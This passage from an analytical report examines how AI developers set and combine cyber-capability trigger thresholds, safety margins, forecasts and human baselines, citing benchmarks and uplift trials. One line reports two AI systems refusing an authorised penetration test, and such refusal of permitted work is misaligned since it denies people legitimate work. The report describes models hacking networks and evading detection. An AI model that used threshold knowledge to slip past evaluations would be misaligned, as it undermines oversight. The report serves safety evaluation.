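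OpenAI said it kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because the model lacked consistency. CVE-Bench is the only test that measures consistency directly, and the new model's advantage on it was about three runs in 102, which could easily be luck. The range results, which OpenAI described as "a clear step up", are better evidence that the model had become more dangerous. OpenAI seems to have reached a sensible verdict, but its formal rule may have depended on the small gain on CVE-Bench.

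Outside testing did not show a similar jump. Irregular, a security company, ran its own hacking challenges on a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex and compared it with two earlier models that OpenAI had not classed as High.

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 72% |
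| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.2 Thinking did at least as well as GPT-5.3-Codex in every category, though the comparison is imperfect because Irregular did not run all the models with the same software. GPT-5.3-Codex also failed every challenge in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. None of these results counted towards the three canary thresholds.

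### All must pass, or any may pass

OpenAI considers excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High, so a model that fails any of them is below High, but passing all three doesn't settle the question. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High threshold, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule that out.

Treating a model as dangerous when in doubt is cautious, but a rule that raises the doubt only after the model passes every test can miss dangerous models. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous model has a 90% chance of reaching the trigger score on each of three tests and a harmless one has a 20% chance. If the tests are independent, the dangerous model passes all three 73% of the time (0.9³), so the rule misses it 27% of the time. The harmless model passes all three less than 1% of the time (0.2³).

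An "any may pass" rule makes missed dangers rarer but false alarms more common. The dangerous model goes undetected only if it fails all three tests, which happens 0.1% of the time (0.1³). The harmless model sets off a false alarm if it passes at least one, which happens 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³).

Real tests are correlated, because a model that is good at one kind of hacking is usually good at others, and a fault in the testers' software can lower every score at once. Suppose each test has the same error rates as before, but half the time a common cause makes all three give the same result, and the other half they are independent.

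| Rule | Missed alarms, independent tests | False alarms, independent tests | Missed alarms, correlated tests | False alarms, correlated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must pass | 27% | 1% | 19% | 10% |
| Any two must pass | 3% | 10% | 6% | 15% |
| Any one may pass | 0.1% | 49% | 5% | 34% |

Correlation between the tests makes the rules' error rates more similar. If the tests always agreed, every rule would miss 10% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones, so running more than one test would be pointless. When tests are correlated, counting three passes as three independent pieces of evidence overstates how much the developer has learned.

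The trigger scores matter as much as the rule. If a developer lowers all three triggers, a dangerous model might pass each test 98% of the time and a harmless one 40% of the time. If the tests are independent, the "all must pass" rule would then miss 6% of dangerous models and wrongly flag about 6% of harmless ones. OpenAI's rule could therefore be cautious if its triggers are low. Readers cannot check this without the trigger scores, and the likely trigger on CVE-Bench, close to 90%, does not look low.

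The rule also fits poorly with the definition of High, which a model can meet in either of two ways. A model might be excellent at finding vulnerabilities but unable to navigate a network. On a plain reading, it would meet the definition in the second way, yet the rule would place it below High because it failed the Cyber Range. OpenAI justifies the rule by saying that severe incidents in the past required all three skills. But those skills need not all come from the model. A competent criminal could get newly discovered vulnerabilities from it and carry out the rest of the attack himself.

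A rule that followed the definition would have a separate set of tests for each route and trigger the safeguards if a model passed either set. Requiring a model to pass every test in a set makes sense if the route requires every skill tested.

### What makes a test worth relying on

A trigger score is only useful on a test that models have not yet saturated. Someone other than the developer should also have checked that the tasks are solvable, the grading is correct and the results can be reproduced. Above all, success on the test has to mean that the harm described in the threshold is more likely.

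Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level CTF tasks from four competitions, is open to outside checking. The tasks are public, and laboratories that did not build the benchmark have run it. It also records how long the fastest human team took on each task, which measures difficulty independently of AI models. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the best of the models available by July 2025 solved 25% of the tasks, and nearly all the tasks that any model solved had taken the fastest team less than 11 minutes. That left plenty of room for improvement, but models have since completed a 32-step simulated attack, so the 2025 result doesn't show whether Cybench can still separate the strongest ones. Its relevance is limited in any case, because each task is a self-contained puzzle.

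CyberGym is more relevant because it uses real open-source software. The model reads a description of a known flaw and has to produce an input that triggers it. Triggering a flaw often just crashes the program, and an attacker needs much more than a crash. In ExploitGym, a newer benchmark, the model starts with the triggering input and has to produce a working exploit. Its 898 cases include some from the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

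BountyBench tests whether models can find, exploit or repair flaws for which organisations offered rewards. The size of a reward roughly indicates how much a flaw matters, which CTF puzzles don't show. But exploiting one valuable flaw is only one stage of an attack. Reaching a trigger score on CyberGym or BountyBench could be evidence for the vulnerability route to High, but neither benchmark tests whether a model can take over a network.

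Assessments of saturation go out of date fastest. A developer should run its best existing model on any of these benchmarks before setting the trigger score for the next model. If the existing model scores 95% and the developer sets the trigger at 90%, every later model will probably reach the trigger, whether or not it has learned anything dangerous.

*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) reviews several of these benchmarks, including Cybench and ExploitGym, and concludes that they give a working definition of "cyber-capable" but do not estimate the real-world risk of autonomous attacks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) argues that pre-release assessments should include realistic cyber ranges that link breaking into a web application with what an attacker does next. In its tests, the best AI systems could exploit real web applications and adapt their attacks to a machine's defences, but could not yet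 attack reliably on their own.

OpenAI needed several tests because each falls short on at least one of these criteria. Its Cyber Range is the most relevant of the three, but it is internal, so outsiders can't rerun it. CVE-Bench is public, but a model that scores 90% has only ten points left to gain. The CTF challenges also come from public sources, and GPT-5.3-Codex's unchanged score on them could mean either that the model was no better at such puzzles or that it had few left to solve.

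### Yellow and red lines

Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, publishes its trigger scores. It uses two kinds of limit that *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) had described. A red line marks an intolerable danger, and a yellow line below it gives early warning. Models below the yellow line need only basic testing, while those above it need more rigorous checks.

In its 2025 report, Shanghai AI Lab proposed two yellow lines for hacking. The lab defines a model's safety score as one minus its test score, so more capable models have lower safety scores. A model crosses the first yellow line if its safety score on Cybench falls below 0.6, meaning it solved at least 17 of the 40 tasks. It crosses the second if its safety score falls below 0.5 on PACEbench, the lab's own test of autonomous attacks.

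| | OpenAI | Shanghai AI Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Early trigger | Canary thresholds on three tests | Yellow lines on two tests |
| Published numbers | None in the GPT-5.3-Codex assessment | Over 40% on Cybench, over 50% on PACEbench |
| How the tests combine | A model must pass all three | Either is enough for a warning |
| Response | Treat the model as High if High can't be ruled out, and add safeguards | Strengthen safeguards and control the release |
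| Upper limit | Critical | Red line, at which development or release must stop |

Anyone with access to a model can check whether it solves 17 Cybench tasks, so these limits are much easier to enforce than OpenAI's. But Shanghai AI Lab based them on the results it had just obtained, and every model it had tested was within them. The highest scores were 25% on Cybench and 42% on PACEbench. The limits could therefore work as commitments about future models, but they were not an independent check on the models in the report.

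The lab also gave each model one run per Cybench task and limited it to 30 messages, which may have kept scores low. It uses Cybench to measure how much a model helps human attackers, although the model does the tasks alone.

Shanghai AI Lab concluded overall that no model had crossed the yellow lines, though it acknowledged that it could not rule out that frontier models had. It advised developers to strengthen safeguards for models close to the lines. OpenAI had much the same doubt about GPT-5.3-Codex and decided to treat it as High. "Cannot rule out" has a definite effect only if the developer has said beforehand what it will do in that case.

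The red line is the ability to cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks, and it has no numerical threshold. The lab considers current benchmarks too narrow and unrealistic to measure that ability. It wants to test models in detailed simulations of critical infrastructure and have security professionals make the final judgment. This is more honest than inventing a percentage, but two panels of experts could reach different verdicts on the same model.

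Even a published threshold loses its meaning if the test changes. In their 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues expanded PACEbench from 15 scenarios to 32. They also gave less weight to single flaws and to getting past defences, and more to finding targets among several machines and to chained attacks. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.335, below the 0.417 that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored on the first version. With the old weights, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored about 0.38, so the reweighting explains about half of the difference. The update's cyber section does not restate the yellow line, and a limit of 0.5 would not mean the same thing on the harder test.

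The update also leaves it unclear whether models can get past strong defences. Liu and colleagues write that no model solved any of the three scenarios with an up-to-date web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious traffic. But their table gives three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, a score of 0.333 on those scenarios, equivalent to one success in three. If the text is right, Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall score falls from 0.335 to about 0.27.

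## Setting the safety margin and forecasting the next result

The safety margin has to cover growth in ability between tests, the time it takes to build safeguards, and any ability that the test failed to bring out.

Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and needs five months to build safeguards. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger. The next model passes it three months later, and the safeguards take another five months, so the margin has to cover eight months of progress.

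The margin can be smaller if the developer is willing to delay a release until the safeguards are ready. Google promised something like this in its first framework, in 2024. If a model reached the trigger before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take extra steps such as running more precise tests. But delays are expensive, and they don't remove all the risk, because staff may use the model in the meantime and a thief could copy its weights.

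### Calculating the margin

If an ability doubles every D months and the margin has to cover G months, the ability will grow by a factor of 2^(G/D) in that time. The trigger should therefore be:

trigger = threshold ÷ 2^(G/D)

The formula suits a quantity such as the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The table uses an invented figure of 32 hours for the time horizon at which the dangerous ability begins.

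| Doubling time | Divisor for a 6-month gap | Trigger | Divisor for an 8-month gap | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 | 19 hours | 2.0 | 16 hours |
| 4.7 months | 2.4 | 13 hours | 3.3 | 10 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 11 hours | 4.0 | 8 hours |

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. More recent estimates of the doubling time for hacking are between four and five months.

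Overestimating the doubling time can use up the whole margin. A developer that assumes eight months and has a six-month gap sets its trigger at 19 hours. If the true doubling time is four months, models will go from just below the trigger to the dangerous level in three months, halfway through the gap. Underestimating the doubling time does less harm. A developer that assumes four months when the truth is eight gets a year's warning instead of six months, and may build safeguards sooner than it needs to. Developers should therefore use the shortest doubling time that the evidence supports.

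The trigger must also be divided by a factor that accounts for ability the testers missed. If skilled outsiders with better tools and more computing power can get a time horizon 1.5 times as long as the testers did, a trigger of 8 hours has to fall to 5.3 hours. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the testers' shortfall equals 2.3 months of progress. Google accepts that other people may put much more effort into getting the best out of a model than its own assessors do, and that its tests should therefore be conservative.

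The formula also assumes smooth growth, but ability jumps whenever a new model comes out, and these jumps can come close together. Google unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks after it launched Gemini 4 Argon, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*. A developer that tested only once every three months could miss a model. It is safer to test every new model and to make the margin at least as large as the biggest jump between past models.

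The most uncertain number in the calculation is the threshold. OpenAI's High threshold and Google's critical level are not stated in hours of expert work, so somebody has to judge what time horizon each corresponds to. If the danger begins at 16 hours instead of 32, every trigger in the table is twice as high as it should be.

### Why the formula fails for percentages

A percentage score cannot keep doubling. AISI found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks 50% of the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024, so the score had doubled more than twice. One more doubling would take it to 100%, and it could not rise further even if the models kept improving.

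How fast a percentage score rises also depends on the mix of tasks in the test. Suppose one model can do any task that takes an expert up to two hours, and its successor can do any task that takes up to six. On a test whose tasks all take between three and five hours, the score jumps from 0% to 100%. On a test with eight tasks that take 15 minutes, 30 minutes, one hour and so on, doubling up to 32 hours, the same improvement raises the score only from 50% to 63%, because the older model solves four tasks and the newer one solves five.

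Dividing a percentage threshold by 2.8 gives a meaningless trigger. For a 90% threshold, the trigger would be 32%, but the score might take a week or three years to rise from there to 90%.

A developer that has only percentage scores can estimate how long each task takes a human expert and convert the results into a time horizon. Alternatively, it can leave a margin larger than the most points any recent model gained over its predecessor. This second method works poorly near the top of the scale. Business Today's *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model for cybersecurity and coding* reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities. No later model can gain more than 11.8 points on that test, so a developer would need to add harder tasks to get early warning from it.

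### Google's alert threshold

Google built its approach around a safety margin. In the first version of its framework, it aimed to test its models every time their effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Effective compute combines a model's size, training data, computing power and improvements in algorithms in one measure. Google planned to design the tests so that a model would pass them before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of a critical level. In version 2.0 (February 2025), Google DeepMind called the trigger on these tests an "alert threshold".

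Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) explains the reasoning for this "safety buffer". If a model doesn't reach the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level. An alert means that Google can no longer assume this and has to look more closely, but it does not prove that the model is dangerous.

Under the current rules, an alert leads Google to assess how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if necessary, and to draw up a response plan, which will usually include safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. It may also move the threshold, or test more often, if models are improving so fast that the buffer is no longer adequate.

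Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the hacking tests in most detail. The company studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading programs. For each attack, one or two experts estimated what every phase had cost the attackers, and the company estimated how much of the phase AI could foreseeably automate. It then identified four skills that such attacks require:

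- Reconnaissance.
- Developing tools for hacking.
- Using existing tools for routine tasks.
- Operational security, which means staying hidden during and after an attack.

An outside company helped Google write 50 challenges that test these skills. Twelve of the challenges are hard enough for an experienced professional. The model can run commands and programs and search the web. It gets between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and passes if any attempt succeeds. Google uses the results to estimate how much money a model would save attackers, because Google's critical level concerns the extra harm a model makes possible.

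| Model | Date | Main finding on hacking | Google's view of the critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Deep Think | Mid-2025 | 6 of 12 hard challenges; alert reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 11 of 12 hard challenges, but 0 of 13 full attacks; alert reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | More capable than Gemini 3 Pro, no scores given; alert reached | Not reached |
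| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | "Significant step up" across the risk areas tested | "Cannot rule out" that the model was approaching it |

Gemini 3 Pro solved two of its 11 challenges through shortcuts that the designers hadn't intended. Google's experts read the records, concluded that the model could probably have solved both properly, and counted them as solved. This is sensible for an alert, which should err on the side of going off too early.

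Google had expected the 12 hard challenges to become too easy, so it had already commissioned 13 more difficult ones. Each simulates a complete attack in several stages, such as reconnaissance, a first break-in, mapping the network and a second break-in. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, which was Google's main evidence that it was below the critical level. Outside testers also found that the model still struggled with hard tasks.

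A score of zero out of 13 is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how much margin is left, because a model that completes three stages out of four gets the same score as one that fails at the first. The number of stages completed would have been more informative, because a model that regularly gets stuck on the last stage may need only a small improvement to complete whole attacks. Google called the results preliminary and did not publish a trigger score for the new challenges.

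Google did not publish the alert threshold on the old challenges either, and its account of that threshold is confusing. It wrote that the jump to 11 challenges took Gemini 3 Pro over the alert threshold, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached an alert threshold. Google revised its framework between the two models, so it may have raised the threshold. It does seem to have changed the alert threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached that threshold, but the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under the revised framework, which Google considers better calibrated to real-world harm.

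Google ran additional hacking tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro because earlier models had set off the alert. It also tested the model with Deep Think, a mode that spends more computing on each problem. Once Google accounted for the cost of that computing, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it, and even large amounts of computing did not make it more capable. The model card gives no scores to support these findings. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a review of the release, complained about the lack of detail.

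Google was much more open about Argon and published a 217-page report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google DeepMind, 2026). In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi quotes the report's summary, where Google writes that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" the critical level for hacking. An unmitigated model is one without its safeguards. Thezvi still found the report frustrating because he often couldn't tell what a score meant.

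Google's term "approaching" is weaker than it looks. In November 2025 the company had a formal label for doubtful cases, "cannot rule out being at the CCL" (critical capability level). "Approaching" is a lower standard, and arguably every model since Gemini 2.5 Pro had met it, because the alert is meant to detect models that are getting close.

Google nevertheless treated Argon more cautiously than that wording required. When it announced the model on 30 September, it limited access to trusted cybersecurity partners because of the model's hacking ability, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. By the time Google announced Carbon, Argon was available in the Gemini app.

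### When every model sets off the alert

An alert is most informative the first time a model sets it off. Google learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro's alert that the buffer might no longer hold. Gemini 3.1 Pro's later alert added almost nothing to that, because a model that solves six hard challenges and one that solves 11 can both set it off.

A run of alerts might mean that the alert threshold is too low or that models are steadily approaching the critical level. The formula gives a rough idea of how low the threshold would be in the first case. The first alerts came in mid-2025, about eight months before the February 2026 verdict that Gemini 3.1 Pro was still below the critical level. If hacking ability doubled every four months, it quadrupled in that time, so the first alerts must have come at less than a quarter of the critical level. If it doubled every eight months, they must have come at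 less than half. Both would be generous margins. But the calculation relies on Google's verdict that the later models were below the critical level, and Google has published little evidence for that verdict on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Only a test on which the models still score differently can show which explanation is right. Google's 13 full attacks could do this if the company published each model's score and set a second alert, for example at three completed attacks. The second alert would need its own response, such as restricting access to the model. Google has introduced "tracked capability levels" for other risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, praises these levels because they lead to action before a risk becomes severe. A tracked level for hacking would have the same benefit.

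Google's rules also allow it to raise the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the company has good evidence that the critical level is further away than it thought. But a developer could raise the threshold just because its models keep crossing it, which is another reason to publish such changes before testing the next model.

To its credit, Google responded to the repeated alerts by keeping its safeguards against hacking in place for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, although it judged both models to be below the critical level. But after the first alert, a developer can no longer rely on the buffer and has to show that each new model is below the critical level.

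### What OpenAI expected

OpenAI published a forecast in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* on 10 December 2025, before the next results arrived. Scores on CTF challenges had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI expected coming models to "continue on this trajectory" and said it would plan and evaluate as though each new model could reach High.

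This is a good planning rule because a developer that builds its safeguards before any model needs them doesn't have to leave a margin for the time they take to build. OpenAI also had a recent precedent, which Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* recalled. In June 2025 the company warned that coming models might pose a high risk of helping to make biological weapons, and the following month it rated ChatGPT Agent as High.

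The statement that each model "could" reach High is much less useful as a forecast. Axios noted that OpenAI hadn't said when it expected the first High model or which types of model might be affected. GPT-5.2-Codex, released later in December, stayed below High, and GPT-5.3-Codex was treated as High in February. The statement fits both results, and it would also have fit two years of models that fell short.

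The expected trajectory is also hard to estimate. The score had risen from 27% to 76% in three months, and another rise of 49 points would have taken it to an impossible 125%. Forecasting with the odds, the number of successes for each failure, keeps the predicted score below 100%. The odds had grown from 0.37 to 3.2, a factor of 8.6, and growth by the same factor again would give a score of 96%.

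OpenAI did not publish a figure like this, so nobody can say whether the CTF scores matched its expectations. GPT-5.3-Codex scored no higher than GPT-5.2-Codex on professional CTF challenges, and the clearest progress was in the simulated networks. The general expectation that a model would soon reach High was right, but the CTF scores alone would not have shown why.

OpenAI's description of High in the post also differs from the one in its framework. The post's description includes models that "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, while the framework's refers to automating whole attacks. A model that helps skilled people but can't work alone might meet only the first description. A forecast needs to use one fixed description of High, or the forecaster can choose the more convenient one afterwards.

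Google also said in 2024 that it intended to forecast when models would reach its critical levels, and in version 2.0 of its framework it promised to assess the likelihood of dangerous abilities before and during training "where appropriate". But the hacking results it published for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro contain no prediction for the next model.

### What a written forecast adds

A forecast that can be checked specifies the test and its version, the number of attempts, the computing budget, the model or date it applies to, and a range for the score. The invented developer's last model scored 40%, its trigger is 70%, and it believes the danger begins at about 85%. Before testing the new model, the developer's forecasters write down that they are 80% sure the score will be between 55% and 75%. The model scores 65%, so the rise is large but expected. If they had written down a range of 38%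 to 50%, the same score would have been a surprise.

After a surprising score, the developer should check whether the test conditions changed or some of the answers leaked into the training data. If neither explains the score, models are improving faster than the developer thought, and it has to recalculate its margin with a shorter doubling time and test the next model sooner. One surprise may still be chance, since even a good forecaster's 80% range misses one result in five.

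An expected rise confirms the developer's view of how fast models are improving, but that pace may itself be alarming. In this example, another gain of the same size would take the next model to 90%, which is a reason to start building safeguards at once. A model that reaches 90% as predicted can do as much damage as one that gets there unexpectedly, so a company that reassures the public by calling a result "in line with the trend" has shown only that it predicted the result.

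Developers can also ask forecasters for the probability that the next model will reach the trigger. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such a forecast as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the model reaches the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 (0.3²) if the model reaches the trigger and 0.49 (0.7²) if it doesn't. The average over many models shows whether forecasters do better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying 50%.

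Scoring the forecasts matters because a developer might otherwise predict very high results so that nothing ever looks surprising. Such forecasts would get poor Brier scores. Asking people outside the company for forecasts would also help, although they know less about the coming model and the developer may not want to reveal commercial secrets to them.

A developer could commit to start building safeguards once its forecasters see a 20% chance that the next model will cross the capability threshold. This would allow for sudden jumps better than a formula based on steady doubling. But nobody can verify a single probability, and a company reluctant to act could simply report 15%. The forecast should therefore supplement a published trigger score, which outsiders can check against the result.

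## Choosing what to compare a score with

A forecast shows whether a developer expected a score, but to judge whether the score indicates danger, an assessor has to compare it with something else. Developers don't agree on what that should be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists developers that compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. These comparisons measure different things, so a developer that doesn't name its baseline can present the same result as a large advance or as nothing new.

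### The previous model

Comparing a new model with its predecessor is easy because the developer already has both and can run the same test on each. The difference shows how fast the developer's models are improving. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Amazon gave Nova Premier and the earlier Nova Pro a set of public cybersecurity questions and 40 public CTF challenges, and counted how many each model solved in a single response.

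A small gain over the previous model is reassuring only if the previous model was safe. Amazon's threshold concerns uplift over other public tools. Comparing two Nova models can't measure that, so the company needed its additional studies with human experts. Jackson and colleagues warn that developers who compare each model with earlier AI may come to treat growing danger as acceptable progress.

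The choice of predecessor can also change the result. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, for example, GPT-5.3-Codex scored higher than GPT-5.2-Codex but lower than GPT-5.2 Thinking. A developer should compare a new model with its strongest earlier one, tested under the same conditions, even if another has a more similar name.

### Human experts on the same tasks

Comparing a model with professionals shows whether it could replace the skilled people an attack would otherwise need. Both sides should get the same information, tools and time, which is hard to arrange. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) gave autonomous AI agents the same challenge descriptions and files as human teams. The agents had up to three attempts per challenge and a budget of roughly $3. But the human participants could use the same Claude models through an assistant, so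 their results weren't a baseline for people working without AI. Poor prompting and gaps in their own knowledge often limited how much the assistant helped.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the most realistic comparison, which took place on a working university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers paid ten professionals $2,000 each to carry out a penetration test, an authorised attack that looks for weaknesses. Everyone started with a student-level account, and the researchers scored up to ten hours of work. They also tested several AI systems on the same network, including two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, which runs several AI agents at once under a supervising model.

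| Entrant | Rank | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 1 | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mixture of models | 2 | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 3 | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 7 | 6 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 11 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 15 | 4 | 19.4 |

Three other AI systems found nothing. Two refused the task and one got stuck early on.

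ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but its rank depends on the scoring. The researchers gave extra credit for technically complex exploits, which ordinary penetration tests don't do. By number of valid findings alone, ARTEMIS would have come third. The ten professionals together found 49 different vulnerabilities, so ARTEMIS would have looked much less impressive against the whole team. GPT-5 came seventh or last depending on the software around it, so the study compared people with complete AI systems, not with models alone.

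The short time limit probably favoured the AI systems, because it helps a system that can investigate up to eight targets at once. Most penetration tests last one or two weeks. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, which helped both sides. Lin and colleagues say they had too few participants for statistical tests. The models they tested date from 2025, so newer ones may do much better.

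An overall rank can hide large differences in skill. Eight of the ten professionals took control of a Windows machine through a graphical interface that ARTEMIS struggled to use. ARTEMIS, working from the command line, broke into an old server that the professionals abandoned because their browsers wouldn't open it. If an attack depends on getting past a step like one of these, the average score is weak evidence of whether the model can do it.

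Competitions provide many more participants. In 2025, the training company Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour CTF event with 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that the analysis covered 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as the human-only teams, and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, but that less-skilled teams did less well with AI.

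Teams chose which category to register for, so those that chose AI may have been better or more motivated to begin with. The results show what people achieved with AI agents, but not how much of the difference the agents caused.

### The fastest human team

Cybench records each task's first-solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it. This time is available even when no expert has done the task under controlled conditions. A model that solves only tasks with first-solve times under ten minutes probably can't do work that takes good hackers a day.

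The fastest time comes from the best team on its best challenge, and it gets shorter as more teams enter. Suppose each team has a 2% chance of solving a challenge within an hour. The chance that at least one team does so is 18% with ten independent teams (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and 87% with 100. An equally hard challenge would therefore probably look easier in the larger competition.

First-solve time can also differ from working time. Five people who solve a challenge together in an hour may have done five hours of work. If a team started with other challenges, it may have spent only part of the recorded time on this one. AISI's estimates of how long tasks take human experts are better suited to measuring a time horizon.

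Another problem with recent competition records is that the human teams may have used AI. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that two teams completed every challenge in the company's 2024 business competition, three did so in 2025 and 15 in 2026. The challenges changed from year to year, so the increase doesn't prove that AI made teams better. Still, anyone who uses a first-solve time from 2026 as a human baseline needs to know what tools the winners had.

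### Attackers without AI

A controlled trial of uplift should randomly assign people to work with or without the model. Otherwise, more skilled people might choose the AI group. The developer also has to say whose uplift it is measuring, since a model may help novices but not experts, or the reverse.

Uplift should be measured as a difference in percentage points. A model that raises attackers' success rate from 0.1% to 0.2% has doubled the rate but added only 0.1 points, while a rise from 40% to 60% is a relative increase of only 50% but adds 20 points. Koessler and colleagues make the same argument about risk thresholds, pointing out that a 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would be much worse than an equal percentage rise in fatal shark attacks.

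There is little evidence from controlled trials. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the main trial, which AISI commissioned from the research institute RAND to study less-skilled attackers. The researchers randomly gave about half of the 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The participants attempted three simulated multi-stage attacks between September 2025 and January 2026.

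The uplift in completing whole attacks was mostly not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this result was not significant either.

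Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack, perhaps because it taught them the basics and kept them motivated. The models' safeguards also reduced the uplift. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the uplift with safeguards on, and the same models might have helped more without them.

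The result went out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands, using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every challenge in under an hour, and the computing cost less than $20 in total. The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful hacking knowledge and stepped in only to deal with stuck processes.

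No novices took part in the retest, so it wasn't a second uplift trial. One model also benefited from progress that another had left on the target, so some of the times and costs may be too low. But if novices can operate Claude Code as easily as the researchers did, the uplift on the harder challenges would be close to 100 points, since almost nobody in the first trial completed them. That uplift wouldn't apply to a well-defended company, because the targets had no active defenders.

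There is less evidence on professionals. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) compared novices and experts at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. With AI, novices understood the programs about as well as experts. AI was least useful for finding vulnerabilities, because false alarms misled people. Reverse engineering is one of many skills an attack requires.

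A benchmark can substitute for some of the missing trials. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, tested whether mid-2025 models would help with eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might attempt, with each harmful goal split into harmless-looking steps. Such a test can show that a model supplies the pieces of an attack, but a trial with novices is still needed to find out whether they can put those pieces together.

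### The cost of the same work done by people

A model that is worse than a professional may still be dangerous if it is much cheaper. The useful figure is the cost per success, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. A model that costs $5 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time costs $50 per success.

Lin and colleagues compared an hourly cost of $18 for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional penetration tester. But the $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour. If the professionals had all worked ten hours at $60 an hour, each valid finding would have cost $46 for the best of them and $87 on average. The corresponding figures are $66 for the more expensive version of ARTEMIS and $30 for the cheaper one. These figures leave out the cost of the staff who watched the AI systems throughout the test, and they give trivial and critical flaws equal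 weight.

Commercial prices are a poor substitute for a measured baseline. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) puts the average cost of a penetration test at $10,000 to $20,000, about a thousand times what RAND spent on its retest. But a commercial test covers a client's real systems, while RAND's challenges were small and undefended. Criminals may also pay people far less than American wages, or use stolen accounts to get computing for free.

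### Google's search for steps that AI makes cheaper

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, March 2025) argued that the main danger was a collapse in the cost of steps that had been too slow, expensive or difficult for most attackers. The researchers wanted to track the cost of a basket of typical attacks, much as economists measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

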